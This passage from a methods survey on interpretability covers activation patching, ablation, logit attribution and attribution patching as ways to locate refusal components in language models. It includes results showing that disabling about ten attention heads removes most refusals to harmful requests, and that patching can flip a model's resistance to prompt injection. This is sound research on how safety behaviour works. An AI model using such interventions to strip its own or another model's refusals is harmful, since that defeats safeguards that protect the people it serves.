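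4. On requests they had not used for the selection, they set each group to its average over benign requests and measured how far the harm projection in the last layer fell.

The experiment covered seven models and excluded one mixture-of-experts model. In all seven, for every group size above 800 neurons, disabling a setting's own group lowered the harm projection in that setting more than disabling either the other setting's group or the matched random group. The two settings therefore rely on partly different neurons. The same procedure with attention heads did not consistently give this result.

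The design has two weaknesses as evidence about refusal. It measures the harm projection, and a model can change its answers without a matching change in that projection. It also includes only one random group, so it can't show how much the effect varies between random groups. With 99 matched random groups, an experimenter could check whether the chosen group had a larger effect than all of them. If the chosen group were no different from the rest, it would have the largest effect by chance in one case out of 100.

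A large patching effect in conversation may not carry over to a model with tools. Wen and colleagues found similar limits in their own method. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the highest flip rate was 21 per cent. When Mistral-7B used tools over several steps, patching the token at which it committed to the attacker's action flipped 28 per cent of cases at layer 16, while noise flipped 31 per cent. The researchers suggest that the decision in these settings is spread over many generated tokens, so no single patch controls it.

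### Activations that no input would produce

Even with matched prompts, a patch combines activations that no single prompt produces together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural activations for some class. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, about 41 per cent farther out than the edge. Patching a head mixes activations in a similar way, since it adds the head's output on the bomb prompt to a residual stream from the pie prompt.

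An unnatural activation can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never uses otherwise. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if any of the units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

where h₁ to h₄ are the four numbers in the layer below. One of the B inputs is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now assigns this input to class A, as the experimenter hoped. But the first two units remain silent, and the answer comes entirely from the third, which no natural input activates. The experimenter would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A, and would be wrong.

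Unnatural activations can also be harmless, for instance if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. Whether they matter depends on the claim. The example shows that adding the difference controls the output, but not how the network normally reaches that output. Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their activations depart from natural ones and repeat the intervention in several contexts, because an effect that is absent in one context can appear in another. For methods that learn which part of an activation to swap, they propose an extra training term that pulls the result towards natural activations with the same meaning. This doesn't apply to plain patching, which involves no training. They also say they have no principled way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

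Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to find the interventions that had succeeded only because of them. For each distance measure, they calculated how often such an intervention scored as less natural than a genuine success, where guessing would be right half the time. On a pronoun-choice task, two common measures were right only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, because the misleading interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A distance that accounts for how activations vary together, as in Nadaf's library, was right 28 to 82 per cent of the time,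 depending on the model and task.

Looking at what happened after the intervention worked better. Liu and Chen reran the model while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This score was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score's accuracy fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models.

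The results for ordinary patching are mostly reassuring. In the unmodified models, no successful patch of a full activation relied substantially on neurons outside their natural range. Even when the patch was an average difference scaled by up to five, at most 0.2 per cent of successes did, which gives some support to scaled patches like the doubled one in Llama-2-7b-chat. But the tasks were about grammar, pronouns and names, and the test almost never detects unusual combinations of neuron values. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of the pathways of that kind that Liu and Chen planted. Methods that search for an effective intervention deserve more suspicion. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of one such method's successes depended on pathways that showed up in individual neurons, when such pathways were present.

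### Averages over opposite effects

Even a specific effect on natural activations can differ in sign between prompts, and the average may then not match the effect on any of them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. Rana then copied the residual stream from a run of the same question without the ban into the run with the ban, at the position where the model computes its first answer token, and recorded the change in the forbidden word's probability. Before patching, the model had used the forbidden word on 125 of the 250 prompts.

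| Layers | Model had obeyed | Model had used the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–23 | rose by 0.01 to 0.06 | fell by 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 24–25 | rose by 0.02 to 0.07 | fell by 0.14 to 0.15 |
| 26–27 | rose by 0.24 to 0.38 | fell by 0.11 to 0.14 |

When the model had obeyed the ban, removing the ban's influence in the last layers made the forbidden word more likely, by up to 0.38 at layer 27. When the model had failed to obey, the same operation made the word less likely, by up to 0.15 at layer 24, which means that in these cases the ban had on average made the model more likely to use the word. Averaged over all 250 prompts, the effect at layer 24 would be only about −0.05, and an experimenter might dismiss the layer.

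Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, so patching the final position there must reproduce the prediction from the run without the ban. The +0.38 at that layer is therefore the total effect that removing the ban has on these prompts, and it does not help to locate anything. Patching at layer 24, which gave −0.15, need not reproduce that prediction.

Grouping prompts by outcome also creates some of the contrast between the groups. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word was ranked most likely, so that word's probability has more room to fall than to rise. In many successes, it has more room to rise. Rana acknowledges this for a related comparison between the two groups. In a refusal study, it is safer to group prompts by something fixed in advance, such as the kind of harm, and to report the spread of effects within each group. Results for refused and answered requests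 are still worth reporting separately, as long as the reader knows about this built-in difference.

### Intervals, selection and held-out prompts

Experimenters should test a component and its control on the same prompt pairs, so that they can compare the two effects pair by pair. Suppose that over 100 pairs a patch shifts refusal by 0.20 on average and its control by 0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the difference of 0.08 has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.083, which includes zero. But refusal is easier to shift on some prompts than on others, whatever the patch. If the two effects correlate at 0.9 across pairs, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.13, and the interval shrinks to ±0.026.

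Patching effects often have skewed distributions, so many researchers compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their prompt pairs, with repeats allowed, recompute the average difference, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. They should draw whole prompts rather than single answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Rana generated 40,000 answers, 16 to each of 2,500 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, 16 of them contain about as much information as two independent answers. In the first version of the paper, Rana drew single answers and also patched into a stored state that earlier patches had already altered. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version, and the new code checks that patching nothing leaves the probability exactly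 as it was.

Sweeps also produce false positives because they test so many components. If none of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B had any effect, about 58 would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level, and the largest estimated effect would typically be more than three standard errors from zero. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for a single head to about 4.1 standard errors. The correction is stricter than necessary when the heads' effects are correlated.

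Even after the threshold is corrected, the measured effect of the top-ranked head is probably too large, because chance probably helped it rank first on those prompts. Measuring the effect on new prompts removes this bias, so the experimenter chooses the components on one half of the prompts and measures their effects on the other half. Rodríguez and colleagues then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure, so that every request was used once for testing. They kept all the wordings of a request in the same half, because a reworded version of a request from the selection half isn't really new. Wen and colleagues similarly split 300 attacks from the two public collections, using one half to compute the averages and the other for testing.

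Choosing a layer requires the same caution. Wen and colleagues found that changing the prompt template could move the highest flip rate to a layer several places away, so they also report a window of neighbouring layers whose flip rates are at least 75 per cent of the peak.

Testing on held-out prompts from the same collection shows only that a result holds for more prompts of that kind. A harder test leaves out a whole kind of request, for example by selecting heads using requests about weapons and testing them on requests about fraud. For prompt injection, the disguised attacks were such a test, because the resistant average came only from direct attacks. It flipped 96.5 per cent of the disguised ones.

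## What a small effect shows

In most sweeps, nearly all effects are close to zero. Patching changes one component while the rest of the model keeps running, so a small effect shows only that the output hardly depended on that component in that setting. A component that contributes to refusal can still have a small effect for at least three reasons. Another component may do the same job, the component may act only together with others, or refusal may build up from many contributions that are each too small to notice.

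### Backups, joint action and small contributions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the comparison with AND and OR gates to all three situations. Backups form an OR gate, and components that act only together form an AND gate. In an ADDER gate, a later component responds to the sum of the signals it receives. For two heads that contribute to refusal, the gates predict these effects:

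| Arrangement | S of one head | N of one head | Both heads patched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Large | Small | Large in either direction |
| AND | Small | Large | Large in either direction |
| ADDER | Part of the total | Part of the total | About the sum of the two |

Some automated searches find only one of the two heads in an OR gate. This happens when a search measures N head by head and leaves a patch in place whenever it has no effect. Patching the first head changes nothing, so the search discards that head and keeps its patch. Patching the second head then has a large effect, because its backup is already gone. The search reports only the second head, so its result depends on the order in which it tests them. When Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds, the subnetworks varied more if the search patched only in this direction than if it combined both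 directions.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether real connections behave like the gates, using GPT-2 small and the name-completion task. They labelled a connection AND if only the search based on N found it, OR if only the search based on S found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

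These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the search based on N keeps more, it will include some ADDER connections that the other search drops, and these will look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore compared searches that kept equal numbers of connections. An experimenter who applies one cutoff to both S and N can also mistake ADDER connections for AND gates.

A sweep can miss small contributions even if it runs in both directions. Suppose the logit difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt is 10, and 50 heads each contribute 0.2 of it. If each head's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompt pairs, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.1, so a typical estimate for one of these heads is two standard errors from zero. In a model with 1,152 heads, the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons is about 4.1 standard errors. The sweep would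 flag only about one of the 50 heads on average, although together they account for the whole difference. A 50% chance of detecting any given one of them would require about 420 pairs.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example from outside refusal. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Ablating the five heads that showed this pattern most strongly removed only part of the gain from this ability, between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent depending on the model. These heads belonged to a larger group. In the four models where the five mattered on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest was well over the effect of removing the whole group. This happens when either removal alone already breaks much of the same computation.

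### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these interactions most clearly, using the same name-completion task. In the prompt about John and Mary, some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others pass this information on, and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. The partner prompt has the same wording but unrelated names, none repeated. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, so a positive effect means the head helps. In S and N, the original prompt replaces the harmful one.

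The table lists five of the 26 heads in the circuit. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads in the model.

| Head | Role | S | I | N | Rank by S | Rank by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction head, helps detect the repetition | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
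| L3H0 | Detects the repetition | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest S of any head, but its N, the effect of removing its activation from the original prompt, is only 0.294. Most of the effect it can have alone disappears when the other heads are processing the same prompt. For L9H6, S and N have opposite signs. Copying its activation into the partner prompt helps, but the model does slightly better on the original prompt without it. An experimenter who measured only N could conclude that this head works against the task.

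L5H5 and L3H0 show the opposite pattern. Copying either head's activation into the partner prompt does almost nothing, because later heads need more than one signal to identify the repeated name. The circuit has nine heads of this kind. Ranking all heads by S leaves eight of them outside the top 26, while ranking by N puts all nine inside. But N underrates four heads that earlier work had identified as backups for the name movers, which fall from ranks 4 to 12 by S to ranks 15 to 128 by N.

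A negative I suggests that another component overlaps with a head, but doesn't show which one. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured the backups again. The necessity effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and L11H2 went from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Three other heads had seemed like good candidates because they resemble name movers and have negative interactions, but their effects barely changed, so their overlap isn't mainly with the name movers.

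Ablating more heads can even do less damage. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values from the partner prompt lowered the score by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit was already ablated, ablating them too raised the score by about 1.1, because without the circuit they pushed the model towards the wrong name. Their effect therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact, and no single number measures their contribution.

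How far S and N disagree depends on the prompts. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 on a grammar task where one word changed from singular to plural or back, and 0.919 on name completion when the two prompts only swapped the names. With unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This pattern follows from the bound on the interaction, which shrinks as the two runs become more alike.

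Very similar prompts make one direction of patching enough, but they also hide components. When the two prompts swap names, both contain a repetition, so the heads that detect repetition differ less in their output between the prompts. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 by N, including L5H5, which ranks second when the partner names are unrelated. S and N can therefore both be small for a component only because the prompts did not vary what it processes.

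### Direct logit attribution

Patching measures everything that follows from changing a component. Direct logit attribution measures only the component's straight contribution to the output score. It relies on the final residual stream being the sum of the outputs of all the components, plus the vector for the input token. The model normalises this sum by dividing it by a scale σ, which depends on the sum's size, and then computes the logits. If we hold σ at its value in the original run, the last step is linear, and each component's share of the logit difference is

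share of c = (u_refusal − u_compliance) · x_c / σ

Here x_c is what component c adds to the residual stream at the final position, and u is the vector that the output layer uses to score a token, with the normalisation's learned weights folded in. A head gets a large share if it writes in the direction that raises the scores of refusal tokens relative to those of compliance tokens. One run gives the shares of all components, so the method takes far less compute than a sweep of patches. A component's share is close to the direct effect that Poonia and Jain measured by patching only the end of the residual stream.

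A component's share differs from its patching effect if later components react to what it writes. If a head writes something that doesn't directly affect the output tokens but that later heads depend on, its share is small and its patching effect can be large. If later components cancel much of what the head writes, its share is larger than its patching effect.

### Compensation by later components

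*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this kind of cancellation in a study of factual recall. Ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even though the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so would encourage backups to develop.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was partial and inconsistent. For the same head, later components compensated for almost none of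 the loss on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction.

Some self-repair occurred even for heads with no component after them, because of the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller scale σ and every remaining contribution grows. For instance, if the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the old σ is 2 per cent larger than the new one, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation alone then produces nearly all of the 0.3 of self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to it. The size of this effect also depends on the replacement activation. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, σ shrank in 91 per cent of cases when they used an activation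 from unrelated text and in every case when they used zero. A necessity effect measured with zeros may therefore be small partly because of normalisation rather than backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain the rest differently. They argue that most apparent backups were already active, counteracting the component before anyone removed it. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured what later parts of the model contributed at each step.

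The contributions changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on when needed would contribute nothing at first and then rise sharply. Lines fitted at three steps predicted two further steps with a median error of 9 per cent of the response range. Of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 16 moved with the central neurons and 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, moved against them. They did not test refusal, and they had picked these parts because their output weights make words for truth and falsehood more or less likely, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

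A small N means different things under the two accounts. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a counterweight always subtracts half of whatever the head writes. Removing the head removes both terms, so the logit difference falls by 1. The head's direct logit attribution is 2, but its net contribution is 1, so the patching result is right. If the head has a true backup instead, N is small even though the head could produce the behavior alone. Measuring S distinguishes the two cases, because S = N = 1 with the counterweight and S is larger than N with the backup. A counterweight that responds in the same proportion in both runs therefore cannot explain the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9.

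### Four tests on refusal and censorship

Frank's study of three chat models concerns a head with the opposite profile: a very small direct share, but a measurable influence on later heads. Frank applied four tests to the matched prompts on political censorship and harmful requests, in this order:

1. Direct logit attribution scored every head by how much more it favoured refusal tokens on the sensitive prompt than on its partner.
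2. A directional intervention altered the part of a head's activation that lies along a direction separating sensitive from ordinary prompts. The measure was how much more likely the partner's answer became after the sensitive prompt.
3. Activation interchange swapped a head's whole activation between the two prompts, which gives N and S on the same measure.
4. A knockout set the chosen head's output to zero, and direct logit attribution then showed whether later heads still favoured refusal as strongly.

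In Qwen3-8B, Frank ran the interchange test on the ten heads with the largest directional effects on a first set of 24 pairs. The head that Frank eventually singled out ranked sixth by directional effect, closing 1.8 per cent of the gap between the prompts, compared with 8.8 per cent for the top head. In the interchange test, however, it had the strongest combination of N and S among the ten. Frank calls it a gate, meaning a component whose state influences whether later heads strengthen the refusal signal. The table lists the small N and S of this head and its counterparts in the other two models alongside the knockout results.

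| Model | N as a share of the gap | S as a share of the gap | Later heads weakened by the knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen head ranks 292nd by direct logit attribution, and four related definitions of the score put it between 277th and 314th, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain its low rank. One likely cause is that the head sits in the middle of the model and writes information that later heads use, little of which points directly towards refusal tokens. Another likely cause is that direct logit attribution counts only what a head writes at the final position, whereas the interchange replaced the head's activation at every position the two prompts shared. If the head influences later heads through earlier positions, that influence appears in N and S but not in its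 direct share.

Effects of about 1 per cent could be due to chance, so Frank multiplied the head's average N by its average S and compared the product with what chance would produce. If the head did nothing, each pair's effects would be as likely to be negative as positive. Frank therefore flipped the signs at random, always flipping a pair's N and S together, and recomputed the product 10,000 times. The observed product was about 70 times the average under random signs, and no random draw reached it. It also exceeded the largest product among all ten heads in every draw, a comparison that accounts for having picked the best of ten.

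This rules out chance as an explanation for the effect, but the effect could still be negligible. The reported figures imply that removing the head's sensitive-prompt activation made each token of the partner's answer about 6 per cent more likely on average, while the full gap between the prompts is a factor of more than 100. That gap also includes the change of topic, and Qwen3-8B refused only a minority of the political prompts, so the 1.13 per cent is a share of everything that differs between the two runs. The head's share of refusal itself could be larger or smaller.

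Multiplying N by S also undervalues heads that act only with others or have a perfect backup, because the product is close to zero however much they contribute. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, the product would be 0.76 for L9H9 but only 0.02 for L5H5, which has the second-largest N in the model. The interchange in Qwen3-8B covered ten heads, so nobody knows whether any of the other 1,142 has a stronger combination.

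Knocking out the head gives better evidence that it affects later heads. In an exploratory check on 20 pairs, removing it reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 per cent on average. Removing ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, reduced them by 3.9 per cent on average and 7.7 per cent at most. In Gemma-2-2B, Frank also reported two heads that come before the removed one and so cannot depend on it. Their measured contributions still shifted slightly, probably because the removal changed the final normalisation, but those of the two weakened later heads changed at least four times as much.

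In each of the three models, one later head contributed more to refusal after the knockout rather than less, with a 95 per cent interval for the increase that excluded zero. These heads may be backups or counterweights. The knockout doesn't show which, because it compares only two states of the early head. Either way, they would reduce how much removing the early head changes the final answer.

### One head and ten heads

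Frank also tested whether interventions changed Phi-4-mini's answers to harmful requests. Two people labelled 33 answers from each of six conditions as refusals or not, without knowing which condition each answer came from. They agreed on 194 of the 198 answers, and a third person settled the rest.

| Heads disabled | Refusals | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | |
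| The early head alone | 32 of 33 | −3.0 (−15.3 to +7.7) |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 of 33 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 of 33 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 | −75.8 (−87.2 to −56.0) |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 | −57.6 (−72.8 to −37.8) |

Disabling the early head made no clear difference, although the interval includes a fall of 15 points. Disabling ten heads across layers ended most of the refusals. Of the 15 labelled requests that appeared in both this condition and the baseline, 11 changed from refused to not refused, and none changed the other way. Disabling the group of 26 had a smaller effect than disabling the group of ten, similar to the result for all 144 heads in GPT-2. However, each group had only 33 answers, so the difference between 14 refusals for the 26 heads and 8 for the ten could be chance.

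The ten heads could produce these numbers simply by adding their contributions, without backing each other up. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 6 and each head contributes 0.7. The probability of refusal is then 99.8 per cent with all ten heads working, 99.5 per cent with one disabled, 92 per cent with five disabled and 27 per cent with all ten disabled. No head compensates for another in this example. Disabling a single head has little effect because the probability of refusal starts so close to 100 per cent. To tell backup from addition, an experimenter would have to measure how much the log-odds change when heads are disabled singly and in groups, and check whether a group's effect exceeds the sum of the single-head effects.

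The test also doesn't show how specific the effect is to these ten heads, because none of the six conditions disabled ten random heads at similar depths. The labels recorded only whether the model refused, so a garbled answer would count as a non-refusal, just as a helpful one would. Frank chose the 198 answers from a set of 720 after generating them, though without looking at their text or labels.

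In Gemma-2-2B, disabling the whole group of candidate heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count, even though Gemma's early head had the largest N of the three models. The rest of the refusal may depend on heads outside the group or on MLP blocks. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks supplied about 23 per cent of the direct contribution on varied prompts and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic, and intervening on heads alone doesn't replace what those blocks compute independently. Saturation could also have hidden a real shift in Gemma's log-odds. The result doesn't support the claim that the candidate heads control Gemma's refusals, but it also doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

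Frank ran the first three tests on nine further models, but did not run the knockout or generate any answers. The selected heads had necessity effects of 1.0 to 4.7 per cent. In each of four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family, the strongest directional effect of a single head was weaker in the larger model. It fell by about a quarter from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, and to about a seventeenth from Phi-4-mini to Phi-4. If this holds more widely, sweeps over single heads will find weaker effects as models grow, even if refusal depends on attention just as much. But four pairs is a small sample, and the study is a single-author preprint that other groups have not yet replicated.

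### Looking for what a sweep missed

Testing every combination of components would take too many runs. Qwen3-8B has 662,976 possible pairs of heads, so patching each pair on 120 prompt pairs would take almost 80 million runs in one direction, and there are far more groups of three or more. A more practical way to look for backups is to patch the strongest components found so far and repeat the sweep with those patches in place, which takes no more runs than the first sweep. A head whose N grows once the others are patched, as L10H2's did in GPT-2, is a candidate backup.

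To detect joint action, an experimenter can instead copy the activations of the strongest components from the harmful run into the harmless one, then add each remaining head in turn. A head that did nothing alone but now strengthens the refusal supplies something the first group lacked. Both procedures depend on the starting group, so an experimenter should repeat them with another, such as all the heads in one layer.

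Patching many weak components together can reveal small contributions that add up, but opposite effects within the group can cancel. It therefore helps to patch the components that favour refusal separately from those that oppose it, using one set of prompts to sort them and another to measure the groups. If a component still has little effect in both patching directions, alone and alongside the groups, the experimenter can give an upper limit, such as "less than 1 per cent of the gap on these prompts". This is easier to defend than "no role in refusal", and readers can see how large a contribution the experiment could have missed.

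## Estimating effects for all components and for whole answers

Exact patching takes one run for each component and prompt pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that an exhaustive sweep can therefore require too much compute to be practical for the largest models. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons. For a single pair of 100-token prompts, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 runs, and doing the same for every neuron takes about 31 million. Researchers who want to cover every component therefore estimate most effects and measure only a few exactly.

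### The activation difference times the gradient

Treat Y as a function of one activation a, and hold everything else in the base run fixed. Patching moves a from its base value to its source value. If Y changed along a straight line over that distance, the slope at the starting point would be enough to predict the result:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · ∇Y(a_base)

The gradient ∇Y lists how fast Y changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying each of these slopes by the change patching makes to the matching number, then adding up the products. If patching moves a two-number activation from (1, 0) to (3, −1), and the slopes are −0.1 and 0.05, the estimate is 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × 0.05 = −0.25.

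This is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It is fast because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of Y for every activation in the model. Each prompt pair needs two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is about four runs, however many components the model has. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, that is about four runs instead of 120,000.

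The gradient has to come from the base run. With δ for the component's activation on the bomb prompt minus its activation on the pie prompt, the estimates are

S ≈ δ · ∇Y(pie run)  and  N ≈ δ · ∇Y(bomb run)

One extra backward pass therefore gives estimates in both directions, and their difference approximates the interaction I. However, attribution patching always estimates the effect of several heads in the same layer as the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't reveal that two of them compensate for each other, although patching them together could.

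### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a patch moves the log-odds of complying from 6 to −6. The probability of complying falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a true change of −0.995. At the starting point, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the log-odds change of −12 gives an estimated change of about −0.03, so a component that turns near-certain compliance into near-certain refusal would look almost irrelevant.

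The slope-based estimate can also overstate the effect. If the log-odds fall from 0 to −6, the probability drops by 0.4975, but the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated change is −1.5, which is impossible for a probability.

Saturation doesn't change the ranking of components within a single prompt pair, because it multiplies all their estimates by the same slope. It does distort averages over pairs, because the slope is about 100 times as steep for a pair that starts near log-odds of 0 as for one that starts at 6. Pairs that start near 0 therefore dominate the averaged estimates, just as they dominate averages of exact changes in probability.

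One remedy is to use a logit measure. In the first example, the estimated change in log-odds is −12, which is exactly right if everything between the component and the output is linear. In real models, attention weights, MLP blocks and normalisation come in between, and these are nonlinear. In GPT-2 small, *Attribution Patching* reports good estimates for head outputs but poor ones for the residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and because of normalisation, a change has to be small relative to the whole residual stream, which is never true when the stream itself is replaced.

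The other remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the base and source values. The total change in a smooth function equals its average slope times the distance, so the estimate approaches the true value as the number of points grows. The estimates for the example with log-odds from 6 to −6 are as follows.

| Points at which the slope is taken | Estimated change in probability |
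|---|---|
| The starting point only | −0.03 |
| Two evenly spaced points | −0.54 |
| Five | −1.005 |
| Ten | −0.995 |

Following a separate path for each component is accurate but slow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for all heads of an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten points per path. A faster version moves the entire input gradually from base to source and uses the same gradients for every component. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this version as a more accurate substitute for plain attribution patching.

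The version that takes less compute estimates something slightly different, because the rest of the model no longer stays in its base state. In the simplest kind of interaction, where Y depends on the component's value times the state of the bypass, the result is exactly halfway between S and N. In constructed case A, where S is −0.06 and N is −0.50, the result would be −0.28. Testing whether a component is sufficient or necessary still requires patching it in both directions.

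### Measured errors and exact rechecks

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five strongest components as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction for how the slope changes along the patching path, which takes one more backward pass. The last column shows results with the correction applied at five points along that path.

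| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On factual recall, even the best estimate was off by about half the range. In Pythia-410M, a single correction made the estimates worse because the patch moved the activation too far for the correction to be accurate. The same happens to a lesser degree in the log-odds example, where one correction changes the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.21. These figures show how large the errors can be, but Zhang and Wang did not measure them for refusal components.

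A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can indicate that the estimate is unreliable. In the log-odds example this ratio is about 6, and anything near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang flagged components with a ratio above 0.3 in Pythia-410M and caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But they flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Relevance patching instead leaves the forward pass alone and changes the rules of the backward pass, so that the gradients better predict the result of a real patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives the formula, which still multiplies the activation difference by the gradient but uses the gradient from the changed backward pass.

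The strongest candidates from any estimate need to be rechecked with exact patching. Rechecking removes components whose effects the estimate exaggerated, but it doesn't recover components that the estimate missed. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Rechecking only the top 20 would have missed this head. Kramár and colleagues identify two kinds of failure in attribution patching that produce such false negatives, and propose modifications that reduce both. They also propose a method for bounding the probability that important components remain undetected.

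A simple safeguard is to patch a random sample of the low-ranked components too. If 59 randomly chosen low-ranked heads all have small effects, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all such heads have large ones. For Qwen3-8B, with 1,152 heads and 120 prompt pairs, the estimates take as much compute as 480 runs. Patching the top 50 heads and the 59 random ones takes another 13,080 runs. The total is about a tenth of the 138,240 runs required for an exact sweep.

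### Effects on connections

Attribution patching also makes it practical to study edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Patching an edge changes what the later component receives from the earlier one, while every other component still receives the original output. This can show that a head affects refusal through one particular MLP block, which patching the head alone cannot.

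The input to a component is, before normalisation, the sum of all earlier outputs. Changing one contribution to that sum therefore changes the whole input by the same vector, and the estimated effect of the connection from u to v is

(u_source − u_base) · ∇Y(input of v)

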